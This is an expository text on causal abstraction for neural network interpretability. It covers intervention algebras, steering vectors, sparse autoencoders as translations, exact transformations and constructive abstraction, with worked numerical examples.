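The signature in this definition can differ from the model's own. The edits to L and R above change the mechanisms of N1 and N2, but they combine like hard interventions on a signature whose variables are L and R. The algebra thus lets us treat something as a variable even if it isn't one of the model's variables.

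### Reducing a sequence to its normal form

With the two laws we can simplify any sequence of hard interventions. Suppose an experimenter performs these on program A, from left to right:

```
S = 10,  X3 = 2,  S = 4,  X1 = 7,  X3 = 5
```

First we delete every item that a later item overwrites. S = 10 goes because of S = 4, and X3 = 2 goes because of X3 = 5. This leaves S = 4, X1 = 7, X3 = 5. Then we sort the remaining items in a fixed order of the variables, say X1, X2, X3, S, T:

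```
X1 = 7,  X3 = 5,  S = 4
```

This is the normal form of the sequence. It contains each variable at most once, so it is a partial setting, and it has the same effect as the original five steps. Program A then returns 4 + 5 = 9.

Two sequences are equivalent if we can turn one into the other by repeatedly swapping neighbouring items that concern different variables, deleting an item whose right-hand neighbour concerns the same variable, or reversing either step. Geiger and colleagues prove that two sequences are equivalent exactly when they have the same normal form.

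To prove one direction, we check that no step changes the normal form. Swapping items about different variables doesn't affect which items are overwritten, and sorting removes the difference in order. Deleting an item that its neighbour overwrites doesn't change the normal form either, because the reduction deletes it anyway.

In the other direction, we check that the steps can reduce a sequence to its normal form. To delete S = 10 above, we move it right past X3 = 2, next to S = 4, and then delete it. Further swaps sort the remaining assignments. If two sequences have the same normal form, we can therefore turn the first into the second by reducing the first to that form and then reversing the steps that reduce the second.

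### The representation theorem

So far the items have been hard interventions, but the reduction uses only their grouping by variable. Geiger and colleagues therefore start from any set of items sorted into groups, even meaningless labels. They form all finite sequences of these items, including the empty one, and treat two sequences as the same when they have the same normal form. They combine sequences by joining them end to end. The result is always an intervention algebra (their Theorem 20).

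To prove this, we have to find a signature whose hard interventions match the sequences. We build one by turning each group into a variable and the items in that group into its values. An item then corresponds to setting its group's variable to that value, and a sequence corresponds to performing those hard interventions from left to right. Four checks show that this works:

1. Sequences that we count as the same give the same hard intervention, because the two laws justify every deletion and swap.
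2. Every hard intervention comes from some sequence, because it sets finitely many variables and we can set them one after another.
3. Sequences that we count as different give different hard interventions. Their normal forms must disagree about some variable, so either they set it to different values or only one of them sets it.
4. Joining two sequences corresponds to performing the first hard intervention and then the second, because both work from left to right.

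The same reasoning applies to soft interventions (Theorem 21). Any collection of soft interventions that each replace the mechanism of one variable, together with everything that results from performing several of them in succession, is also an intervention algebra. Both laws hold because replacements on different variables give the same result in either order, and a second replacement on the same variable overwrites the first.

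Suppose the collection contains two rules for Y, "X exceeds 5" and "X is at most 5". In the matching signature, Y has a counterpart Y* whose two possible values are these rules. A rule that makes Y depend on X is therefore a value that we can give to Y*.

The match needs care when a group contains only one item, because its variable then has only one possible value and setting it doesn't change any model. Setting it is therefore the same function from models to models as doing nothing, although the two are different in the theorem. We can avoid this problem by treating hard interventions as partial settings instead of functions, since X = x and the empty setting are different settings.

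Theorem 21 must also include an operation that does nothing, because performing replacements in succession doesn't normally produce one. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) lists this operation in its version of the definition, alongside the two laws.

### Counting the elements

Geiger and colleagues define the algebra by comparison with hard interventions, but we can describe it more directly using the normal form. A normal form gives each variable either one value or none. When we perform one intervention and then another, each variable takes the value from the second if there is one, and otherwise keeps whatever the first gave it. Each variable therefore has its own algebra, consisting of its values and a do-nothing element, in which a later value replaces an earlier one. The whole algebra is the product of these, restricted to interventions that set only finitely many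 variables.

In the example with X and Y, X contributes eleven options, its ten values and doing nothing. Y contributes three. There are 11 × 3 = 33 hard interventions:

| What the intervention sets | Number |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 |
| Only X | 10 |
| Only Y | 2 |
| Both | 20 |
| Total | 33 |

This description gives two quick tests for a proposed set of edits. Applying any element of an intervention algebra twice has the same effect as applying it once, because the second application sets the same variables to the same values. No element can undo another, because after an intervention sets a variable, later ones can change its value but can't restore its original mechanism.

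### Edits that pass and edits that fail

Fixing one decimal digit of a stored number passes. Let p be the position of the digit, counting from 0 at the right, and let q be its new value. Geiger and colleagues write the edit to a mechanism F as

```
new F(v) = F(v) − ((F(v) // 10^p) % 10) · 10^p + q · 10^p
```

where // is division without the remainder and % 10 gives the remainder after dividing by 10. For 472 with the tens digit set to 9, the formula removes 70 and adds 90, which gives 492. If we then set the tens digit to 3, we get 432, the same as if we had set it to 3 at once. Setting the units digit to 5 as well gives 435, whichever of the two digits we set first.

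An edit can fix some digits of a stored number while the other digits continue to depend on the input. For example, if a mechanism returned 472 on one input and 815 on another, it returns 492 and 895 after an edit that sets the tens digit to 9. To do this with a soft intervention, we would have to write out a new rule for the whole number. These edits combine like hard interventions on a signature with a separate variable for every digit of every stored number.

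Negating a mechanism does not belong to any intervention algebra. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a variable takes the values 0 and 1, and they replace its mechanism F with 1 − F. Making this replacement twice restores F, but repeating an element of an intervention algebra never undoes it. Redescribing the model in other variables therefore wouldn't help.

Adding a steering vector fails too. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activity of a group of neurons, for instance to change the tone or subject of the text a language model writes. If the vector is u, the edit replaces F(v) with F(v) + u. Applying it twice adds 2u, and adding −u undoes one application. Steering vectors satisfy the first law, because the order of additions doesn't matter, but a later addition doesn't overwrite an earlier one.

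Steering passes if we write it as a soft intervention. Treat the whole group of neurons as one variable, and let F₀ be its original mechanism in the network. The intervention replaces the group's current mechanism with F₀(v) + u. Repeating it has no further effect, and a second steering vector replaces the first. By Theorem 21, such edits form an intervention algebra. Similarly, in the example with Y, "replace the rule with x ≤ 5" passes and "negate the rule" fails, although both produce the same result from the original model. Whether an edit passes depends on what it does to every possible model, including those already edited.

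The soft version of steering applies to only one particular network, and it discards other edits to the same neurons. An experimenter who steers first toward politeness and then toward brevity gets only brevity, whereas adding both vectors might give short, polite text.

One might hope to keep such edits separate by setting the amount of activity in each direction instead of adding to it. The component of a vector h along a direction u of length 1 is h · u, the sum of the products of their entries. To set this component to c, we move h along u by the difference:

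```
new h = h + (c − h · u) u
```

Doing this twice has the same effect as doing it once, and a later value for the same direction overwrites an earlier one. With perpendicular directions, the order is irrelevant as well, so the edits form an intervention algebra. With other directions, it can fail. Suppose two neurons both start at 0, and we want to set the component along (1, 0) to 1 and the component along (1, 1)/√2 to 0:

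| Edit we perform first | After the first edit | After both edits |
|---|---|---|
| Component along (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

In both cases, the second edit changes the value that the first one set. In the first row, the component along (1, 0) ends at 0.5 instead of 1. In the second row, the component along (1, 1)/√2 ends at about 0.71 instead of 0. This happens because the two directions are not orthogonal, so moving along one also changes the component along the other.

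The problem is how the edits move the vector, since the two components can be controlled separately. Only the point (1, −1) has both desired components. We can reach it by setting the first component while holding the second fixed, which means moving along (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). If each edit holds the other component fixed in this way, applying them in either order gives (1, −1), and the edits form an intervention algebra.

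This remedy works only if the directions are independent. Two neurons can have at most two independent directions, so with a third we couldn't change one component while holding the other two fixed. This limit matters for sparse autoencoders, which are used to find many more features than there are neurons.

### The parallel with assigning values in a program

Programmers know the two laws from assignment statements. After `x := 3` followed by `x := 5`, x is 5, as if the first statement weren't there. The statements `x := 3` and `y := 5` give the same result in either order. Geiger and colleagues observe that such assignments form an intervention algebra. Hard interventions combine in the same way, although they change a model's mechanisms rather than the contents of memory.

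The statement `x := x + 1` breaks the second law for the same reason a steering vector does. It adds to the old value of x, so running it twice has a different effect from running it once.

Geiger and colleagues add that every intervention algebra has the same structure as the assignments to some set of variables. This claim is too strong as worded, because they give all the variables the same domain of values. If n variables each have k possible values, their assignments generate an algebra of (k + 1)ⁿ elements, so the algebra of 33 elements above could match only a single variable with 32 values. It doesn't, because assignments of different values to a single variable never commute, but setting X to 3 and setting Y to true do. The claim holds if each variable can have its own domain.

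### Ordering interventions by inclusion

One hard intervention can include another. Setting S to 10 and X3 to 5 includes setting S to 10. Geiger and colleagues define this for any intervention algebra, using only the way its elements combine:

x ≤ y if y ∘ x = y.

An intervention x is below y if performing x after y changes nothing. For hard interventions, this means the partial setting x is part of the partial setting y, the ordering Rubenstein and colleagues used in 2017. Doing nothing is below every intervention. Setting S to 10 and setting S to 4 are not comparable, because whichever is performed second overrides the first. An intervention that sets k variables has 2ᵏ interventions below it, counting itself and doing nothing, since we can include or omit each of its values.

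The definition has to put y first. If it required x ∘ y = y instead, setting S to 4 would be below setting S to 10 and also above it, because the later value replaces the earlier one.

The ordering helps to show that a set of edits can obey both laws and still not be an intervention algebra. Consider two edits that impose a minimum on a mechanism. One raises every value below 3 to 3, and the other raises every value below 5 to 5. Repeating either edit has no further effect, and applying both in either order gives a minimum of 5. The two edits therefore obey both laws if we assign them to different groups, as if they concerned different variables.

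But the minimum of 3 is below the minimum of 5, and with hard interventions we could always perform the remainder separately. For example, if one intervention sets S and another sets S and X3, a third sets only X3. No edit in this set does only what the minimum of 5 adds to the minimum of 3. The set therefore doesn't meet the definition, which requires a complete match with the hard interventions on some signature.

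When two models have different variables, a map from interventions on one to interventions on the other should preserve this ordering. If one intervention includes another in the first model, the same should hold for their counterparts in the second. This requirement makes sense even for edits that don't form an algebra. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* uses parametric interventions, which may violate the algebra's laws. Like earlier definitions of abstraction, it requires only that the interventions on each model be partially ordered and that the map preserve the order.

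### Separate parts need not be meaningful parts

Geiger and colleagues use the algebra to define the units into which a network might divide. Their examples of separable parts are individual neurons, perpendicular directions in the space of activity, and components such as attention heads, which move information between positions in a text in a language model. They propose calling a set of variables modular features if the variables form an intervention algebra and can be reached by redescribing the network without losing any detail. They deliberately leave open whether the right units are neurons, directions or something more complicated.

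It also admits units that nobody would choose. A stored number's decimal digits pass the test, and so do its base-7 digits. In base 7, 472 is 1243, because 472 = 343 + 2 × 49 + 4 × 7 + 3. Setting the 4 to 0 turns 472 into 444, which changes two of its decimal digits. In either base, each digit can be changed without changing the other digits in that base, and the algebra gives no reason to prefer one base to the other. A person who wants to know how a program handles prices will probably find the decimal digits useful and the base-7 digits confusing.

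The algebra also does not show that a network uses its separable parts. Its laws concern operations that apply to every model with a given signature, so they hold whether or not a network relies on a certain direction. To find out whether it does, we need to perform the edits and observe the output. Geiger and colleagues therefore treat the usefulness of any particular division as a hypothesis that experiments can refute.

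Geiger, Harding and Icard value the guarantee of separate control because it lets an experimenter change one variable without changing the others. They also worry that the edits providing this control may be complex or unnatural. The edit in the example with L and R took one line of arithmetic, but in a large network, an edit that combines just as neatly might need a formula that no one could read, and the quantity it controls might not match any human concept.

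## When two models count as descriptions of the same computation

An experimenter can set L in the neurons N1 and N2 even though neither neuron holds it. We still need a criterion for when such an edit counts as setting one of an algorithm's variables. The low-level model is the detailed one, such as the network, and the high-level model is the simpler one proposed to explain it.

Program A is the low-level model. The high-level model, which we call the parity program, has the same five variables as program A, but each one can only be even or odd. S is even if X1 and X2 are both even or both odd, and odd otherwise. T depends on S and X3 in the same way.

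Two maps connect the programs. The map τ translates settings by replacing each number with its parity, and ω translates interventions, so that S = 10 becomes S = even.

We can find the parity of T after an intervention in two ways. If the inputs are 1, 2 and 3 and we overwrite S with 10, we can run program A, get 13, and translate that to odd. Or we can translate the intervention first and solve the parity program, where S is even and X3 is odd, so T is odd. The two methods agree for every hard intervention because the parity of a sum depends only on the parities of the numbers added.

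A high-level model whose variables record only whether each number is positive, negative or zero wouldn't work. Setting S to 5 and X3 to −3 makes T = 2, while setting S to 1 and X3 to −3 makes T = −2. Both interventions translate to "S positive, X3 negative", but T is positive in one case and negative in the other, so no high-level rule for T fits both.

Geiger and colleagues call a model M* an exact transformation of a model M under τ and ω if

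τ(Solve(M_i)) = Solve(M*_ω(i)) for every intervention i in the domain of ω.

The left side is the result of intervening, solving and then translating the solution, while the right side is the result of translating the intervention and then solving. If a model has several solutions, τ translates each of them and the two sets must match. The interventions can be any interventionals, provided that those considered on each model form an intervention algebra. Exact transformations can also be chained, so a researcher can first redescribe a network in new variables and then simplify the result.

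### Why the maps must be partial, surjective and order-preserving

Because ω is a partial map, it can leave some interventions without a translation. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, show why this is needed with an election that has 99 voters in three groups of 33 and a campaign that can run two advertisements. The high-level model keeps the advertisements, but replaces the individual votes with a total for each group and the final count with the winner. Making voter 3 vote yes has no clear counterpart in this model, since it doesn't fix the total of any group. If ω had to translate every intervention, it would have to map this one to some high-level intervention, and the models would fail to match for a reason unrelated to the advertisements.

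The map τ is partial for a similar reason. A network might represent a triangle by one pair of neuron values and a square by another, while the pairs in between represent no shape. If an intervention in the domain of ω leads to a setting where τ is undefined, the condition counts as false.

Surjectivity requires every high-level setting and every high-level intervention to be the translation of a low-level one. Without this requirement, the high-level model could include variables that have no counterpart in the low-level model. Suppose we describe program A by the parity version of program B, in which S' = X2 + X3, and let τ compute the parity of S' from X2 and X3. The two models then agree on every input. But surjectivity rules out this pair of maps, because no setting of program A translates to "X2 even, X3 even, S' odd". If we allowed the pair, the consequences of overwriting S' would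 go untested.

Order-preserving means that if one intervention includes another, its translation includes the other's translation. Suppose we drop this requirement and leave the inputs of program A at their placeholder value of 0. Setting S to 0 then changes no values, and neither does setting T to even in the parity program, so we could match S = 0 with T = even and the equation would hold. We could also match the larger intervention S = 0, X3 = 5 with X3 = odd, since both make T odd. Each match is correct by itself, but together they make no sense, because adding an intervention on X3 in one model removes the intervention on T in the other. If ω preserves order, the translation of the larger intervention must include T = even, which contradicts the odd T in program A.

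### From the 2017 definition to the current one

Rubenstein and colleagues proposed exact transformations in 2017 for probabilistic models with hard interventions. In their version, each intervention produces a probability distribution over settings, and translating the low-level model's distribution must give the high-level model's distribution. They applied exact transformations to removing variables from a model, describing a changing system by its resting state, and replacing groups of variables with averages.

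Beckers and Halpern go through the case of averages. A small version without noise is:

```
Y1 = X1 + 2·X2        Y2 = 2·X1 + X2
```

The average of Y1 and Y2 is always three times the average of X1 and X2, because X1 and X2 each contribute three times their value to the total of the Ys. For example, X1 = 1 and X2 = 3 average 2, and the resulting Y1 = 7 and Y2 = 5 average 6. If the equations were instead Y1 = X1 + X2 and Y2 = X1, the same inputs would make the Ys average 2.5, but swapping the inputs would make them average 3.5. The high-level model would then have to give two different average outputs for the same average input.

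The example also restricts interventions to setting all the Xs, all the Ys or both. Setting Y1 alone isn't allowed because, with Y1 fixed at 0, the average of the Ys is (2·X1 + X2)/2, which the average of the Xs doesn't determine.

In 2025, Geiger and colleagues replaced distributions with solution sets, and hard interventions with interventionals that form an intervention algebra. Their definition applies to a specific pair of maps, τ and ω, whereas the 2017 definition takes τ as given and requires only that some suitable ω exist. They regard this difference as inessential, but writing ω down still helps someone reading an explanation of a network, because ω specifies which edit to the network counts as setting which variable.

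### Redescribing a model without losing detail

The parity program discards information, because many settings of program A have the same translation. If τ is a bijection, it pairs the settings of the two signatures one-to-one and nothing is lost. Any such τ turns a model M into a new model, which Geiger and colleagues call its bijective translation. The mechanism of a new variable X is

F*_X(v*) = Proj_X( τ( F( τ⁻¹(v*) ) ) )

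where F applies all the mechanisms of M at once. Reading from the inside, we translate the new setting back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, translate the result forward, and pick out the value of X.

The same τ determines which edit to the old mechanisms corresponds to a hard intervention i* on the new variables:

new F(v) = τ⁻¹( τ(F(v)), with the values in i* written over it )

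We compute the values the old mechanisms would return, translate them into the new variables, overwrite the chosen ones, and translate the result back into the old variables. The edit that set L to 5 without disturbing R had this form, with τ turning N1 and N2 into L and R. These edits form an intervention algebra because each is paired with one hard intervention on the new variables, and the edits combine in the same way as those interventions.

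A bijective translation is always an exact transformation, and the proof is short. Suppose v is a solution of the edited model. Then v equals what the edited mechanisms return:

v = τ⁻¹( τ(F(v)), with i* written over it )

Applying τ to both sides cancels the inverse:

τ(v) = τ(F(v)), with i* written over it

Since v is τ⁻¹(τ(v)), the new mechanisms return τ(F(v)) at the setting τ(v). The last line therefore means that τ(v) satisfies all the equations of the new model after the hard intervention i*. Every step also works in reverse, so each solution of the new model comes from a solution of the old one. The argument requires only that τ be invertible, so it also covers cyclic models and nonlinear translations.

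### Two bits at an angle of 20 degrees

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes whether two bits are both 1. The inputs X1 and X2 are each 0 or 1. Two neurons store them in coordinates rotated by 20 degrees, and the output Z has to undo the rotation:

```
Y1 =  0.940·X1 + 0.342·X2
Y2 = −0.342·X1 + 0.940·X2
Z  = 1 if 1.282·Y1 + 0.598·Y2 = 2, and 0 otherwise
```

The numbers 0.940 and 0.342 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, rounded here. The weights in the last line are their sum and difference, which makes the weighted sum equal to X1 + X2. The four inputs lead to these values:

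| X1 | X2 | Y1 | Y2 | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.342 | 0.940 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.940 | −0.342 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.282 | 0.598 | 1 |

Each neuron depends on both bits, so both neurons are polysemantic. Together they determine the bits exactly:

```
B1 = 0.940·Y1 − 0.342·Y2
B2 = 0.342·Y1 + 0.940·Y2
```

Suppose the input is 0, 1 and an experimenter wants to change the first stored bit to 1. The experimenter might overwrite Y1 with 1.282, its value on the input 1, 1. The neurons then hold 1.282 and 0.940. Reading the bits back gives about 0.88 for B1, which should be 1, and about 1.32 for B2, which should have stayed at 1. The two bits add up to about 2.20 instead of 2, and the output stays at 0, although it should be 1 when both bits are 1.

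Such damage doesn't always make the output wrong. If Z were 1 whenever the weighted sum was at least 1.5, the same edit would produce the right output even though both bits would be wrong.

The interventional that τ induces for B1 = 1 first reads the second bit from the mechanisms, then rebuilds both neurons around it:

```
b2 = 0.342·F_Y1(v) + 0.940·F_Y2(v)
new F_Y1(v) =  0.940 + 0.342·b2
new F_Y2(v) = −0.342 + 0.940·b2
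```

On the input 0, 1, b2 is 1 and the neurons become 1.282 and 0.598, the same values as on the input 1, 1, and the output is 1. On the input 0, 0, b2 is 0 and the neurons become 0.940 and −0.342, the same values as on the input 1, 0, and the output is 0. Both neurons change in each case, but the second bit stays the same.

The translated model has the mechanisms B1 = X1, B2 = X2, and Z = 1 if B1 + B2 = 2. It describes the same system as the original equations, but makes it clear that the system computes whether both inputs are 1.

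### Modular features

B1 and B2 are modular features under Geiger and colleagues' definition because they form an intervention algebra and are accessible through a bijective translation. Y1 and Y2 also meet the definition, through the translation that changes nothing. The coordinates at any other angle meet it too, because every rotation has an inverse.

The angle of 20 degrees is special only because each new variable then depends on a single input. At 50 degrees, each would again depend on both bits.

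Some methods choose the translation from data. Principal component analysis, for example, rotates activations toward the directions in which they vary most. It wouldn't find the bits here if the four inputs are equally common, because the pair Y1, Y2 then varies by the same amount in every direction and the method doesn't single out any angle.

Many researchers expect concepts in networks to correspond to directions in activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. If it is correct, rotations are the only translations needed. Geiger and colleagues also allow nonlinear translations, such as normalizing flows, which are neural networks designed to be invertible. This avoids excluding meaningful features in advance, but it makes a successful match less informative, because a match is easier to find when more translations are allowed.

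### Sparse autoencoders as translations

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a list of n activations into a much longer list of k features, and a decoder, which turns the features back into activations. Training penalizes errors in the reconstructed activations. It also penalizes large features, so that most features are 0 on any given input. Geiger and colleagues claim that if the reconstruction is perfect, the encoder and decoder can be viewed as a bijective translation and its inverse.

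Perfect reconstruction means that encoding an activation and then decoding it returns the same activation. A bijection also requires the reverse, that decoding any code and then encoding the result returns the same code. This can fail badly even in a tiny autoencoder with one activation h and two features:

```
Encoder:  P = ReLU(h)    N = ReLU(−h)
Decoder:  h = P − N
```

The reconstruction is perfect. For example, the decoder recovers 3 from the code (3, 0) and −2 from (0, 2). At least one feature is always 0, so the code is also sparse, but no activation has the code (3, 2).

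Suppose h is 3 and an experimenter sets N to 2. The code becomes (3, 2), and the decoder turns it into 1. If we encode that activation again, we get (1, 0), so N has gone from 2 back to 0 and P has dropped from 3 to 1.

These edits also break both laws of an intervention algebra:

| Edits, starting from h = 3 | Final activation |
|---|---|
| Set N to 2 | 1 |
| Set N to 2, then again | −1 |
| Set N to 2, then P to 3 | 3 |
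| Set P to 3, then N to 2 | 1 |

Repeating an edit changes the result, and so does reversing the order of edits to different features.

The problem is general because a typical encoder has a single layer, which can map an n-dimensional space only onto a set of at most n dimensions, perhaps with folds. When k is larger than n, nearly all codes are therefore unreachable.

Geiger and colleagues' claim is true if we count only the reachable codes, since the encoder pairs those one-to-one with activations. But the features are then no longer separate variables. In a signature, any value of one variable can occur with any value of another, whereas here a positive P rules out a positive N. Some edits are still safe, depending on the starting code. For example, changing P from 3 to 5 or to 0 is safe because the resulting codes are reachable.

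Geiger and colleagues add that reconstruction is never perfect in practice, so they treat real sparse autoencoders as approximate transformations. Better reconstruction would reduce that error, but it wouldn't make the unreachable codes reachable. Someone who edits a feature once and checks only the network's output might miss the problem, which appears only when they encode the edited activation again.

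### The objection that too much passes

Beckers and Halpern argue that exact transformation is far too broad. In one of their examples, two unrelated models are exact transformations of each other. They trace the problem to two features of the 2017 definition.

Exact transformation compares probabilities, and some choices of probabilities can hide a causal difference. Suppose two models each have variables X and U, set to 0 or 1 by separate fair coin flips. In the first model, Y = U, so X has no effect on Y. In the second, Y = U if X = 0 and Y = 1 − U if X = 1, so changing X always changes Y. Since U is fair, Y is 1 half the time in both models, whatever value anyone gives X. The models have the same distribution under every hard intervention, and each is an exact transformation of the other. If U is instead 1 with probability 0.6, Y is always 1 with probability 0.6 in the first model, but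 in the second that probability is 0.6 when X = 0 and 0.4 when X = 1.

The other feature is that a modeler can choose ω separately from τ, as in the match between S = 0 and T = even. Order preservation excluded that match only because ω also had to translate an intervention on X3. If S = 0 and doing nothing are the only interventions allowed on program A, the match is no longer excluded, and the parity program represents an intervention on S as an intervention on T.

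Beckers and Halpern propose a series of relations, each stricter than the one before:

| Relation | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Uniform transformation | A convenient choice of probabilities can no longer hide a difference |
| Abstraction | τ determines which interventions match |
| Strong abstraction | All potential high-level interventions matter, not only the allowed ones |
| Constructive abstraction | Separate groups of low-level variables each correspond to one high-level variable |

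The second of these excludes the match between S = 0 and T = even, because τ turns S = 0 into S = even. Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful in practice. They show that it covers both the usual ways of combining small variables into larger ones and all the examples given by Rubenstein and colleagues.

*Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) raises the same objection with its own example. A high-level model that is missing a causal relationship still counts as an exact transformation, with the same τ and the same allowed interventions as the model that includes the relationship. Several odd choices of τ also count, including some that swap values only because they are equally probable.

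The 2025 definition has no probabilities, so the coins are no threat to it. But it offers many more interventions to choose from, and this makes the freedom in choosing ω more serious. Programs A and B show how serious. Let τ keep X1, X2, X3 and T as they are, and replace S with

S' = S + X3 − X1

This is a bijection, since S = S' + X1 − X3. Let ω match the hard intervention S' = c in program B with the soft intervention S := c + X1 − X3 in program A, and leave interventions on the other variables unchanged.

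On the inputs 1, 2, 3, program A stores 3 in S. This translates to 3 + 3 − 1 = 5, the value program B stores in S'. If we set S' to 10 in program B, it returns 11. The matching edit sets S to 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 in program A, which then returns 8 + 3 = 11. The same algebra holds for all other numbers, so program B is an exact transformation of program A.

Hard interventions, which overwrite a stored value with a constant, still distinguish these programs. The matching edit makes S depend on X3, which has no arrow to S in program A, so it isn't a hard intervention. Setting S to 10 in program A makes S' equal to 10 + X3 − X1, which varies with the inputs instead of being a constant.

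One could conclude that the definition is wrong, or that it is right and S and S' are two ways to divide up the same sum. The second conclusion is hard to accept if we want to know which pair of numbers a program adds first. To find out, we have to restrict which edits count as setting a variable, and that restriction can't come from the equation in the definition.

### The same condition in category theory

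Lorenz and Tull restate these definitions to show what they have in common. They give each model a set of queries, questions it can answer, such as how its outputs depend on its inputs after someone sets S. An abstraction translates low-level values into high-level ones and pairs up the queries. For each pair, answering the low-level query and then translating the answer must give the same result as translating the input and then answering the high-level query. In category theory, translations that meet this condition for every pair form a natural transformation.

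The framework can map queries up, from the detailed model to the abstract one, or down. Setting S to 10, 12 or −4 in program A always corresponds to S = even in the parity program, but mapping S = even back down would require choosing among infinitely many even numbers. Exact transformations therefore use ω to map interventions up. The more abstract query "set S to some value" can be mapped down from the parity program to program A without this ambiguity. Lorenz and Tull show that constructive abstraction has this downward form. They consider it more fundamental for many familiar definitions, and prove that every downward abstraction has a corresponding upward one.

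Their framework also suggests a stricter relation, in which each high-level mechanism must match a combination of low-level mechanisms. The parity program meets this standard because its rules for S and T each match the addition in program A on their own. In general, a constructive abstraction only has to yield the right answers to queries about the whole model. Lorenz and Tull work out which groupings of variables satisfy the stricter relation, but leave open how often ordinary examples do.

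### When a group counts as one agent

Researchers outside interpretability also use the stricter relations. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when several agents can be treated as one. They give every variable a companion variable whose value is the rule that the original variable follows, so an intervention can set an agent's strategy. A hard intervention on the companion can then be a soft intervention on the original variable.

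Their relation, mechanized abstraction, extends constructive abstraction to such models. The abstraction is strong if every high-level choice of rules has a low-level intervention that implements it. A group counts as a collective agent if a valid high-level model represents it as a single variable that responds rationally to some goal.

One application is to actor-critic systems in reinforcement learning. The critic minimizes its error in predicting the reward for each action, and the actor picks actions to maximize the predicted reward, so neither directly maximizes the actual reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single agent that maximizes the actual reward is a strong mechanized abstraction of the system. This supports the intuition that the system as a whole pursues reward.

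They also simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who vote on how much their country pollutes. The interventions lowered individual citizens' preferences for pollution, as a tax might. Jørgensen and colleagues modeled each country as one agent with preferences of the same form as a citizen's, and trained a neural network to find ω. They compared the errors with those of a baseline that ignores the interventions:

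| Voting scheme | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating a country as an agent predicts its pollution well under the first two schemes. It fails when one randomly chosen citizen decides, but random outcomes are hard to predict under any model, so this failure may not show much about agency.

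In general, Jørgensen and colleagues require only that ω be built from maps between matching groups of variables. They believe any further restriction has to come from the context. In the voting example, they assume that the interventions change only one of the two ratios that determine a country's behavior, because the data cannot identify both.

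## Constructive abstraction: grouping variables and merging values

Program B counted as an exact transformation of program A because the edit that set S' could depend on X1 and X3. Constructive abstraction rules out such edits. It sorts the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, and setting a high-level variable must mean overwriting its whole group with constants.

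Geiger and colleagues call such a sorting an alignment. It has two parts:

- Each high-level variable X has a non-empty group Π_X of low-level variables, and no low-level variable belongs to two groups. Any leftover variables go into a separate group, Π_⊥, which has no high-level counterpart.
- Each high-level variable X has a map π_X, which turns settings of its group into values of X. The map may leave some settings without a translation, but it must reach every value of X.

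These two parts determine both τ and ω. To translate a total setting v, we apply each map to its own group:

τ(v) gives each X the value π_X( Proj_Π_X(v) )

To translate a hard intervention i, we do the same for the groups that i sets:

ω(i) gives each X whose group i sets the value π_X( Proj_Π_X(i) )

An intervention has a translation only if it sets complete groups and does not set any variable in Π_⊥. A high-level model H is a constructive abstraction of a low-level model L under an alignment if H is an exact transformation of L under these τ and ω.

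The parity program is a constructive abstraction of program A. Each group contains one variable, and each map takes a number to its parity. Program B is not a constructive abstraction of program A if we align each input with itself, T with T, and S' with S. On the inputs 1, 2, 3, program A stores 3 in S and program B stores 5 in S'. On the inputs 1, 2, 4, program A still stores 3, but program B stores 6. The map for S' would therefore have to send 3 to both 5 and 6.

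This result depends on the variables we start with. If we first redescribe program A in terms of S' = S + X3 − X1, the new model is program B itself, so the alignment is trivial. We can mix variables this way before constructing an alignment, even though the alignment itself can't mix variables from different groups.

Geiger and colleagues trace the idea of grouping variables back to at least 1961, in work by Herbert Simon and Albert Ando. Beckers and Halpern gave the explicit definition for causal models but didn't allow partial maps.

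### Three operations that make up every alignment

We can build any alignment from three simpler ones:

| Operation | What happens to the variables | What happens to the values |
|---|---|---|
| Marginalization | Some of them go into Π_⊥ | The rest keep theirs |
| Variable merge | Each group becomes one variable | Its values are the settings of the group |
| Value merge | Each variable stays separate | Several values may become one |

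Given an alignment, we first drop the variables in Π_⊥, then merge each remaining group into a single variable, and finally use π_X to merge the values of that variable. Applying the three operations in this order gives back the original alignment.

Dropping variables from a finite acyclic model always yields a constructive abstraction. We replace each dropped variable with the right-hand side of its own equation wherever it appears, as when we removed S from program A and got T = X1 + X2 + X3. The remaining variables take the same values as in the original model under any intervention on them.

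However, we cannot test what the smaller model omits. For any acyclic network, dropping every intermediate variable gives a constructive abstraction that maps inputs directly to outputs, and programs A and B share the same one.

The definition of ω also affects whether we can safely drop variables. In a preprint of their paper, Geiger and colleagues matched a low-level intervention with a high-level one if both were compatible with the same high-level settings. Overwriting S with 10 is compatible with every setting of a high-level model that lacks S, so under this definition it matches doing nothing. But overwriting S changes T, so T = X1 + X2 + X3 would not be an abstraction of program A.

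Under that definition, a variable could be dropped only if overwriting it never affected the rest. Philosophers of science call a causal relationship stable or insensitive when it holds up under changes in background variables, and according to the preprint, its version of marginalization guarantees perfect stability. This requirement is too strict for explaining networks, because the neurons an explanation leaves out usually affect the output. The published definition avoids the problem by not translating interventions on dropped variables.

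Merging variables is also safe. Each value of the merged variable is a setting of all the variables in its group, so the solutions stay the same apart from notation. But we can no longer set only some of those variables, which is why making one voter vote yes had no counterpart in Beckers and Halpern's election.

Merging variables can, however, create a cycle. Suppose we merge X1 and T in program A into one variable. S depends on X1 and T depends on S, so the merged variable and S depend on each other. The equations still have one solution, because each part of the merged variable follows from values that don't depend on that part.

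### When merging values is safe

Merging values can fail, because values that we merge may have different effects. The preprint has a minimal example. X is 0 or 1, Y is 2 or 3, and the mechanisms are:

```
X = 0        Y = X + 2
```

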